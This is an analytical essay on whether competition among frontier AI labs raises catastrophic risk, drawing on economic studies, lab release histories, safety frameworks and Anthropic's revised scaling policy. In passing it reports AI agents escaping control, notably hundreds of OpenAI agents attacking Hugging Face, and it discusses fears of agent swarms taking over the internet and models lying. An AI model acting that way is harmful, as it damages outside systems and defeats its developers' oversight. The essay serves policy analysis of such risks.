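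The games are more useful for what they suggest about agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. The facilitators came to think that a guarantee of each side's autonomy was critical, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese lead if such a guarantee protected Western states. In Armstrong's terms, the guarantee lowers enmity, because losing the race no longer means losing control of one's country. The facilitators also thought that the few players with enough resources and understanding of the risks could have an unusually large effect. Such a player could raise the danger by racing ahead, or lower it by sharing safety research and bringing others into an agreement. A founder who hopes to do good by entering the race would have to do the latter.

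### How a race affects scientific work

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and usually get most of the credit if they publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied about 20,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. These scores let researchers measure the quality of rushed work separately from the importance of the protein.

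Hill and Stein first predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known before the work began. They then checked whether more promising proteins attracted more races, counting a race when a second team submitted its version of a protein before the archive had released the first team's. The chance of a race was about 6 percent for proteins at the 10th percentile of predicted citations and about four percentage points higher for those at the 90th. Teams finished the more promising structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years. The quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the gap between the median and the 25th percentile of a normal distribution.

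Controlling for proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, which suggests the gap isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, a gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically clear. In publicly funded groups that were meant to solve a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first, quality fell less as proteins became more promising. That supports the view that competition was a cause, though the groups may have differed in other ways.

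Hill and Stein also asked scientists to imagine a project that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be working on. Across several fields, those who imagined a likely rival expected to work faster and do fewer checks. Among 341 structural biologists, however, the drop in the proportion who said they would repeat the main experiment was not statistically significant (p = 0.123).

The loser of a scientific race still keeps much of the reward. In a related study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations. So a race can apparently lower quality even when second place is worth having, as it is for AI labs that sell to the same large market. But the study of quality measures competitive pressure, which isn't the same as the number of teams. The share of projects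 in a race is also so similar for promising and unpromising proteins that racing can explain the whole quality gap only if scientists feared many rivals who never appeared in the data. Hill and Stein do consider their count of races a noisy measure of that fear.

In the 1970s, structural biologists avoided races by publishing the news when they had grown crystals of a protein, and other teams usually left that protein alone. Hill and Stein say this custom collapsed once the field became too large. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful leader had a similar purpose. The biologists' custom failed even though its trigger was clearer, since a team either had crystals or didn't. This is only one case, and the historical record doesn't show whether the growing number of competitors alone ended the custom.

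### What more rivals did to car inspections

New York's vehicle inspection stations offer the best data on the effect of the number of competitors. Private garages test whether cars pollute too much, at a price the state fixes. A driver wants to pass, and a garage that passes the car may keep a customer for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks.

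The average pass rate was 93 percent. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's age, model and mileage. Because only seven cars in a hundred fail, this means that with each additional rival, stations passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed. The rise associated with the first rival was about three times this average. Leniency kept increasing up to about the sixth rival, although the estimates for the most crowded areas are imprecise.

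Several comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not respond to nearby rivals. Stations also didn't become more lenient towards luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. But the stations' locations weren't random, and the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it.

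The results for new stations are especially relevant to a founder who expects to be more careful than the incumbents. In its first year, a station with no nearby rivals had a pass rate almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. But each rival raised the new station's pass rate by about 0.29 points, four times the effect on established stations. If the effect of each rival stays constant, a new station is stricter than an established one until it faces about five rivals, and more lenient after that. Bennett and colleagues attribute new stations' stronger response to their need for customers. Of the stations that opened during the study, 40 percent closed within a year. A careful start is therefore poor evidence of how a new competitor will behave once its survival depends on winning customers.

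A test that was harder to fake seems to have removed most of the harm from competition without reducing the number of competitors. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, but doing so also resets several indicators, which stay unset until someone has driven the car for some distance. The state allowed two unset indicators on cars built before 2001 and only one on newer cars, which made the newer ones harder to pass dishonestly. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among older cars but had almost no effect among newer ones.

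Bennett and colleagues also describe earlier research by Becker and Milbourn on companies that rate the safety of bonds. Borrowers pay for their own ratings and prefer high ones. When a third major agency grew to compete with the existing two, ratings rose and became less informative. This case resembles the question about AI labs because it involves a new competitor in a field of very few. However, the agencies' customers had a direct interest in inaccurate ratings.

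A study of carmakers, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, similarly found more emissions cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers used data on real emissions and measured competition by each company's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. In this case, buyers didn't have to know about the fraud, because cheating could help a company offer a more attractive car.

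### When competition makes a service safer

Competition has had a different result among hospitals, even where prices are fixed, as they are for car inspections in New York. In 2006, the English government introduced reforms to make hospitals compete for patients. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals in places where patients had more or fewer alternatives, before and after the reforms. Where patients had more alternatives, they became less likely to die, and their treatment cost no more.

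The difference between the hospitals and the garages is probably who suffers from poor work. Patients want good treatment because they may die without it, whereas drivers gain from a dishonest pass on an emissions test and other people breathe the fumes. Competition pushes a business to give customers more of what they want, which includes safety only if they want it for themselves and can judge who provides it.

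The evidence from airlines is mixed. After the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, competition increased and accident rates continued to fall. This doesn't prove that competition made flying safer, because aircraft and training also improved and the government kept its safety rules. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially smaller ones. If competition reduces profits, it could therefore weaken safety at some airlines even while the industry as a whole becomes safer. Yet airlines have a strong reason to avoid crashes, which publicly kill their customers and can ruin the airline.

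Economists disagree more deeply about banks. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that competition in the United States had reduced the value of owning a bank. He estimated each bank's market power from its market value relative to its assets, and found that banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses. A bank that expects larger future profits has more to lose by failing. Similarly, an extra AI lab could give its rivals less reason to be careful if it reduced the profits they would lose in a catastrophe.

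*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) showed how competition could instead make bank lending safer. Banks with little competition can charge higher interest, and borrowers who owe more may take bigger risks to repay their loans. Competition lowers interest rates and can make these borrowers safer. This mechanism depends on loans and has no obvious counterpart in AI, so the argument that competition leaves firms with less to lose carries over more easily. But a lab's staff would have reason to avoid a catastrophe that killed everyone, including them, even if the company made no money.

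### Which comparisons fit frontier AI

These industries differ in who bears the harm from poor work and in whether the customer can judge its quality.

| Setting | Who bears the harm | What the customer can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Car inspections | People who breathe polluted air | Whether the car passed, which matters more to the driver than accuracy |
| Bond ratings | Investors who rely on the rating | Whether the rating is favourable |
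| Protein structures | Scientists who use the structure | Some of the quality, from published scores |
| Hospitals | Patients | Some of the quality, from reputation and results |
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Major accidents, but little of the maintenance |
| Banks | Depositors, lenders and taxpayers | Little about the bank's risks |

An AI lab resembles a hospital when its mistakes hurt its own customers, as when a model gives bad medical advice or deletes a company's files. It is more like a garage that inspects cars when it tests for loss of control, because customers don't notice those tests and most of the people in danger aren't customers. A business that wants an AI agent to work without interruptions may even prefer the riskier product, much as a driver prefers a lenient inspector. The inspection results are therefore a better guide to extinction risk than the hospital results.

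Liability gives companies in many industries more reason to be careful, because courts can make them pay for harm to outsiders. It works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. It could still help indirectly if the precautions that prevent smaller accidents also prevent larger ones. A lab that expected to pay heavily for accidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face would have a reason to contain its systems better, however many competitors it had.

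New York's experience suggests that licences and inspections aren't enough on their own. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its emissions-testing stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, according to Bennett and colleagues. Stations facing more competition were still more lenient where the test was easy to cheat. The tighter limit on newer cars worked because engineers already knew how to identify a faulty car and needed only a test that was harder to fake. Nobody has a comparably reliable test of whether a highly capable AI system will remain under control, so regulators would find it harder to protect AI safety from competition in this way.

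The other industries also had chances to correct their mistakes. Airlines and their regulators learned from crashes. Hill and Stein found that later teams recovered most of the quality lost in rushed protein structures, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. By that measure, the races were wasteful but rarely did permanent damage. AI labs can also learn from accidents that people survive, and competition may even speed up the repairs, but no one could learn from an extinction. Even a small loss of caution could therefore do far more harm than the modest effects measured in these industries.

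## What labs did when a rival moved ahead

Researchers have fewer countable records from AI labs than from garages or protein scientists, because the labs choose which dates, test results and policies to publish. Much of what outsiders know about the labs' decisions comes from unnamed staff.

A rival's progress raises the danger only if it leads a lab to do something it would not have done anyway. If a lab brings a release forward by three months, it has to take the time from training, product work or safety testing. Safety testing is the easiest to shorten, because the lab needs enough training to beat the rival's model and customers notice an unfinished product. But labs also release models because the models are ready, customers want them or investors expect them. Two releases close together are therefore little evidence that the first hastened the second, unless the second lab's earlier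 plans are known.

### Google after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had already built a comparable system, LaMDA, but had held it back, partly because executives feared that its false statements would hurt the company's reputation. Within three weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews of possible harms.

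Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tried Bard had begged the company not to launch it.

Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case on record, because the reports describe a change in its review process. Technical readiness doesn't explain the timing, since Google had shown LaMDA in 2021. Demand explains some of it, because ChatGPT's popularity made it clear that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. Google might have acted even if it had learned this another way. The case is limited evidence on whether one more competitor raises extinction risk, since the danger at stake was false answers and Google was reacting to its first serious rival in chatbots.

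### Claude 3 and GPT-4o

Claude 3 ended GPT-4's long lead in early 2024, and critics of Anthropic expected it to have a similar effect on OpenAI. OpenAI presented its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests into one week, and that managers had invited staff to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

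Several people have said the testing period was short, but nobody has shown that Claude 3 was the cause. OpenAI held its event the day before Google's annual developer conference, so it may have been thinking more about Google. GPT-4o was also faster and cheaper than its predecessor and could hold a spoken conversation, all of which customers wanted. It wasn't much better than GPT-4 at dangerous tasks, so the rush probably did little harm in itself. Rushed testing would matter more if OpenAI continued it with models that could do serious damage.

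### Testing and reporting in 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had already said three days before R1 appeared that it would come out in about two weeks. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published the tool's safety report on 25 February. It isn't clear which releases Altman moved or by how much.

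In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to run safety tests that had once taken months. One person had spent six months testing GPT-4, while some testers of the new o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

Both explanations may be right. Automation speeds up tests for known dangers, but it helps less with finding behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Labs were also releasing models more often, with smaller improvements that each needed less testing. Testing time may therefore have fallen much further per release than per unit of progress.

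Several companies also published their safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published a short report about three weeks later. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1 in April because it didn't consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its report in August. A late report doesn't prove that testing was late, and none of the three companies named a rival as the reason. Hardly any law required the reports, which could equally explain the delays.

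Anthropic changed a safety standard shortly before having to meet it. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, required stronger protection against users who want to make chemical or biological weapons and against thieves who want to copy the model. According to the policy's list of changes, on 14 May 2025 the company exempted itself from protecting the model against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that ASL-3 was in force.

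Anthropic's stated reason was that a weapon-maker is more likely to get help by tricking the public model than from a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it months earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues had understood ASL-3 to cover such insiders. He thinks protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic set its own launch date, and no public evidence shows whether a rival's plans influenced it.

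In December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook it on many tests. Altman postponed work on advertising and other products to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later, though it said it had been preparing the model for months. Press reports on the code red don't mention any cut in safety work.

Anthropic made a smaller reversal in 2026. It had decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no copy of what business customers send to its models, but then changed its mind. Zarkesh counts this as a safety policy that gave way to competition. Customers who handle confidential data had good reasons to object anyway, but a lab has more reason to heed an objection when the customer can move to another lab. The three flagship releases within ten days that November also look like a race, though release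 dates alone can't show who was reacting to whom.

### Anthropic's position on advancing the frontier

In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish its research on making models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The policy did not limit what the company built. A month later, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. The company also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. When it launched Claude 3 in 2024, it said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes.

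By autumn 2026 the position had hardened. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions that troubled him. The list includes the company's comment, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place", and its heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. His examples show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they don't show whether safety work requires first place.

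These statements fit Zarkesh's account that the company gradually came to want faster progress, although he joined in October 2024, so he saw only the later part of the change himself.

People still dispute whether Anthropic ever promised not to push the frontier. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic says he thought Anthropic had made such a promise, but many employees disagreed with him. He says employees told him to ignore any vague assurances about capabilities and hold the company to the RSP instead, which was an explicit commitment. Another critic says Amodei told early investors that Anthropic would not advance the frontier, and that they believed him. These claims are about private conversations, so outsiders can't settle them.

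Competition is only one possible reason for the shift. In 2022 Anthropic had too little money and computing power to lead for long, so it had less to lose by holding back than it would later. Its leaders may also have become more confident in their safety methods, or concluded that governments listen mainly to the largest companies. Leaders of a company that had grown used to its revenue might sincerely give any of these reasons, even if the revenue had influenced their thinking.

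### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Several safety frameworks contain clauses that let a company relax its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. These clauses rest on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what already exists. The reasoning is that a company achieves little by protecting its own model if criminals can already get the same help from another company's unprotected one.

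In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found such reasoning, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research institute in London.

| Company | What could lead it to accept weaker safeguards | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
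| OpenAI | Another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | The clause covers protection against theft |
| Meta | The feared disaster could happen without Meta's particular model | How Meta would judge this is unclear |
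| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Microsoft treats this as one part of a wider assessment |
| Amazon | Publicly available research or tools already give similar help | It is unclear whether "tools" includes rival models |

Anthropic's 2023 clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the authorities. In October 2024 the company widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clauses in their first frameworks and added them in 2025. The spread of these clauses shows that labs were preparing for careless rivals, but not that any lab has used one.

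### When weaker safeguards add no risk

A company can use such a clause honestly only if it establishes that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add meaningfully to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are hard to establish. Anthropic wasn't certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for ASL-3, and a company knows far less about a rival's model than about its own. Outsiders also can't see many safeguards.

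Even with perfect information, the third claim holds only in special circumstances. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions: criminals must know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable, and the third unlikely because two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone.

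The marginal-risk argument fails for loss of control, the kind of accident most often linked to extinction, unless the labs' systems would all fail together for the same reason. A terrorist needs only one source of help, so a second may add little risk. But each system that might escape its developer adds its own risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control. A second such model could double the chance, and if both escaped they might make each other more dangerous.

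If five companies in turn each accept a 5 percent increase in the total risk as too small to matter, the total ends up 28 percent higher. Williams and colleagues also warn of a faster decline, in which the other companies lower their standards to match those of the least responsible one.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offending rival is meant to prevent that, and it would work if companies could judge each other accurately. But suppose two companies' safeguards both start at 100 on some scale, and each company rates the other's 10 percent too low. The first sees its rival at 90 and drops to 91. The second then sees the first at about 82 and drops to 83. Both have kept their word but are now less careful than they were at the start.

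An extra competitor makes these clauses easier to trigger, because one careless developer is enough to release all the others from their stricter safeguards. A careful entrant doesn't prevent this, since the clauses depend on the least careful lab, not the average.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build those safeguards in time. The company withdrew that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February.

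Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the policy recommends that every developer whose models can dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing those models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and regular reports on the dangers.

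Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay as needed to match them.

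The first commitment closely resembles the result of Armstrong's model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. That commitment would seldom apply while labs are exchanging the lead every few weeks. The second becomes harder to trigger with every new competitor. If each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 64 percent with two rivals and 41 percent with four. More labs therefore make Anthropic less likely to be bound by either commitment.

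Anthropic's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

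Karnofsky also gives reasons that depend less on rivals. The company would have had to pause if it declared a model dangerous enough to reach the next level, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it wasn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. The higher levels would also have required protection against the most capable governments, and he saw no way to achieve that within two years without stopping or nearly stopping development.

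Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological misuse was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He expects labs to spend a long time in this uncertain position, in which a company that stopped would seem to be raising a false alarm. His argument is a serious answer to critics who think that giving up billions would shock governments into action, but nobody had tested his prediction.

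Technical difficulty explains why Anthropic couldn't meet its old standard in time, but competition is the main reason given for changing the standard instead of waiting. A lab with no rivals could have paused until it had better security. Still, no particular rival's advance seems to have prompted the change. Anthropic loosened its promise because it expected pressure, before keeping the promise had required a pause. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the revision for about a year.

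Karnofsky disagrees with the usual view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a joint pause. He believes some companies close behind the frontier would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms may sustain a slowdown through mutual trust doesn't apply to those companies. He chose not to name them, so the claim is hard to check.

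Much of the criticism concerned trust. The critic who remembered a promise about capabilities says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Other commenters on Karnofsky's post argue that the policy was never a commitment if Anthropic could rewrite it at will, and one points to the money the company's leaders stand to gain. Karnofsky replies that the policy always had an escape clause and that he always expected fundamental changes, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treats the abandoned commitments as a question of whether the company can be trusted.

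Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), first viewed the policy negatively but became more favourable. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They had doubted that the company would ever really pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise it would break under pressure. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that it still largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They think Anthropic's own argument should also lead it to push harder for regulation.

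If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead under the new policy, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals', and its board and an independent trust have to approve the report. These procedural requirements make it harder to go ahead, but they don't limit how much danger the company may accept.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases other than the two listed. In July it clarified its threshold for automated research. The threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up the work but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing. Anthropic's stated aim of identifying the start of dramatic self-improvement is sensible, but a threshold that the company can redefine as its models approach it is a weak restraint. Anthropic's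 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of its new voluntary goals almost three months early, by completing an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons safeguards. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies work harder towards goals they can reach, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

### Whether more labs explain faster progress

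AI has advanced faster since 2024, and over the same period more labs have competed closely for the lead. The arrival of reasoning models fits the timing of the acceleration at least as well as competition does. In May 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model, OpenAI published research on rewarding each correct step in a model's reasoning. So the work that led to reasoning models had started before Claude 3 or any other rival caught up.

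Bengio and colleagues say recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer. Larger training runs also continue to help. Competition may have contributed to both. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and fear of falling behind and customer demand are both obvious reasons to spend so much. Competition probably did more to spread the new methods than to lead to their invention. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and Google and Anthropic had their own within about half a year of OpenAI's release.

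One way to estimate a lab's contribution is to remove its models from the record and see how far the top score falls. In the June 2026 scores, removing Anthropic changes nothing, because OpenAI's best model was slightly ahead. Removing OpenAI lowers the top score by 0.3 points. Removing both leaves Google in front, 6.2 points below the actual top score, or about five months behind at the recent rate of progress. This method captures only each lab's direct contribution, leaving out what the other labs learned from the missing one and how much harder they worked because of it, which are the effects in dispute. Without its two rivals, Google might have been years behind its actual position or hardly behind it at all.

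The indirect effects would be hard to see in such data even if they were large. A sympathetic observer of Claude 3's release guessed that it might have brought advanced AI forward by three months at worst. At the recent rate, scores rise 3.5 points in three months, but the confidence interval for one leading model's score is about 12 points wide. A long series of scores can reveal a change in the trend, but it can't separate the effect of one more lab from the effect of a new training method or a larger budget.

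Internal records would be much better evidence. Reuters' account of ChatGPT's hurried launch is valuable because it describes an order Altman gave when he learned of Anthropic's plans. Records of budgets and training schedules could show whether labs speed up research itself or only release finished models sooner. That distinction matters a great deal for extinction risk, because releasing a finished chatbot earlier doesn't necessarily bring a far more dangerous system any closer.

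A slowdown at one lab is another way to measure how much competition affects its rivals' pace. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. If competition sets the pace, its rivals should feel a little less hurried. If their schedules don't change, either Anthropic was putting less pressure on them than its critics believe or the delay was too short to matter.

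## Whether careful labs change what their rivals do

Anthropic's founders expected the company to make its rivals safer as well as itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that other companies can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, that responsible practices attract talented people and so push rivals to adopt similar practices, and that public reports on risk help society oversee the labs. He claims that a company run this way could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

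Recruitment is the mechanism Amodei describes most concretely. Many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He says that once a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and a rival notices when it loses one. Competition for researchers would also give labs a commercial reason to copy each other's safety work. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim.

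In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic makes other labs hurry, even as it makes them more careful. He thinks the added care doesn't make up for the hurry if even the most careful lab isn't careful enough.

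Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and the history of safety frameworks supports this. The footnote is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark, after the White House accord, that you can't do safety from second place.

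### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first policy of its kind. At the time, Anthropic's best model was well behind GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals, advised Anthropic on the policy and published its own general case for such policies the same month.

| Date | Who published a framework | What governments were doing |
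|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | The White House had obtained safety promises from seven companies in July, and Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI (trial version) | The British summit had taken place the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit opened a few days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (draft) | The deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul was about to expire |
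| From July 2025 | Several companies, in revised versions and legal filings | The European Union published a code of practice, and California passed a law requiring frameworks from January 2026 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably followed Anthropic's example when they published their safety policies. Like Anthropic's, both policies defined dangerous capabilities in advance and attached safeguards to them. Both companies competed with Anthropic for researchers, and no law required them to publish a policy. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit, and OpenAI said then that it was writing one.

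The summits explain the timing of the frameworks published in 2025 much better than competition does. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in roughly the last week before it. If they had needed to match Anthropic to attract staff or customers, they could have published at any time in the previous 16 months. Anthropic can still claim some credit, because it had shown governments that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business.

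The frameworks share a format, but they differ in what would make a company stop. Anthropic's first policy required a pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI's first version barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from developing a model further if its risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind's framework described possible protections without committing the company to particular ones. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out loss of control. xAI set a limit for dishonesty that a model would meet if it lied less than half the time on a particular test.

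A careful lab can also set a bad example. Anthropic had a clause for relaxing its safeguards in response to a careless rival, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own two years later.

Companies have kept their promises unevenly. About ten of the 16 that signed in Seoul had published something by the Paris deadline. xAI said its final version would follow its draft within three months, but it took six. In 2025 a group led by Jennifer Wang used companies' disclosures to score 16 of them on the promises they had made to the White House. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. On protecting their models from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that had good security but said nothing about it would have scored badly, so the figures are better evidence about openness than about safety.

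California's law applies to companies that wouldn't voluntarily copy Anthropic. However, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document for the state but follows a separate policy. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

Organizations outside the frontier labs therefore did much of the work of developing and spreading the frameworks. METR helped develop the idea, and governments set the deadline that brought in most of the companies. They did need a company willing to go first, and METR could not have used the recruitment mechanism that Amodei describes, since it doesn't compete with the labs to build models. But the company that went first was not leading the field. The spread of frameworks is a fair argument for having a careful company near the frontier, but it only weakly supports that company pushing the frontier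 forward.

### Promises and pauses in 2026

A lab gives up more by slowing down than by publishing a policy, so the events of 2026 are a stricter test of whether labs follow each other's example. In July, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and slowed other development after hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI said that the pause lasted two weeks and that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

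Two leading labs held back in the same summer, but probably neither was following the other, since each had its own accidents to deal with. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar though less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

Amodei published that essay on 12 September and adopted the employees' phrase. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build better AI. He also feared that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend).

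His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators about the same access as an employee, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

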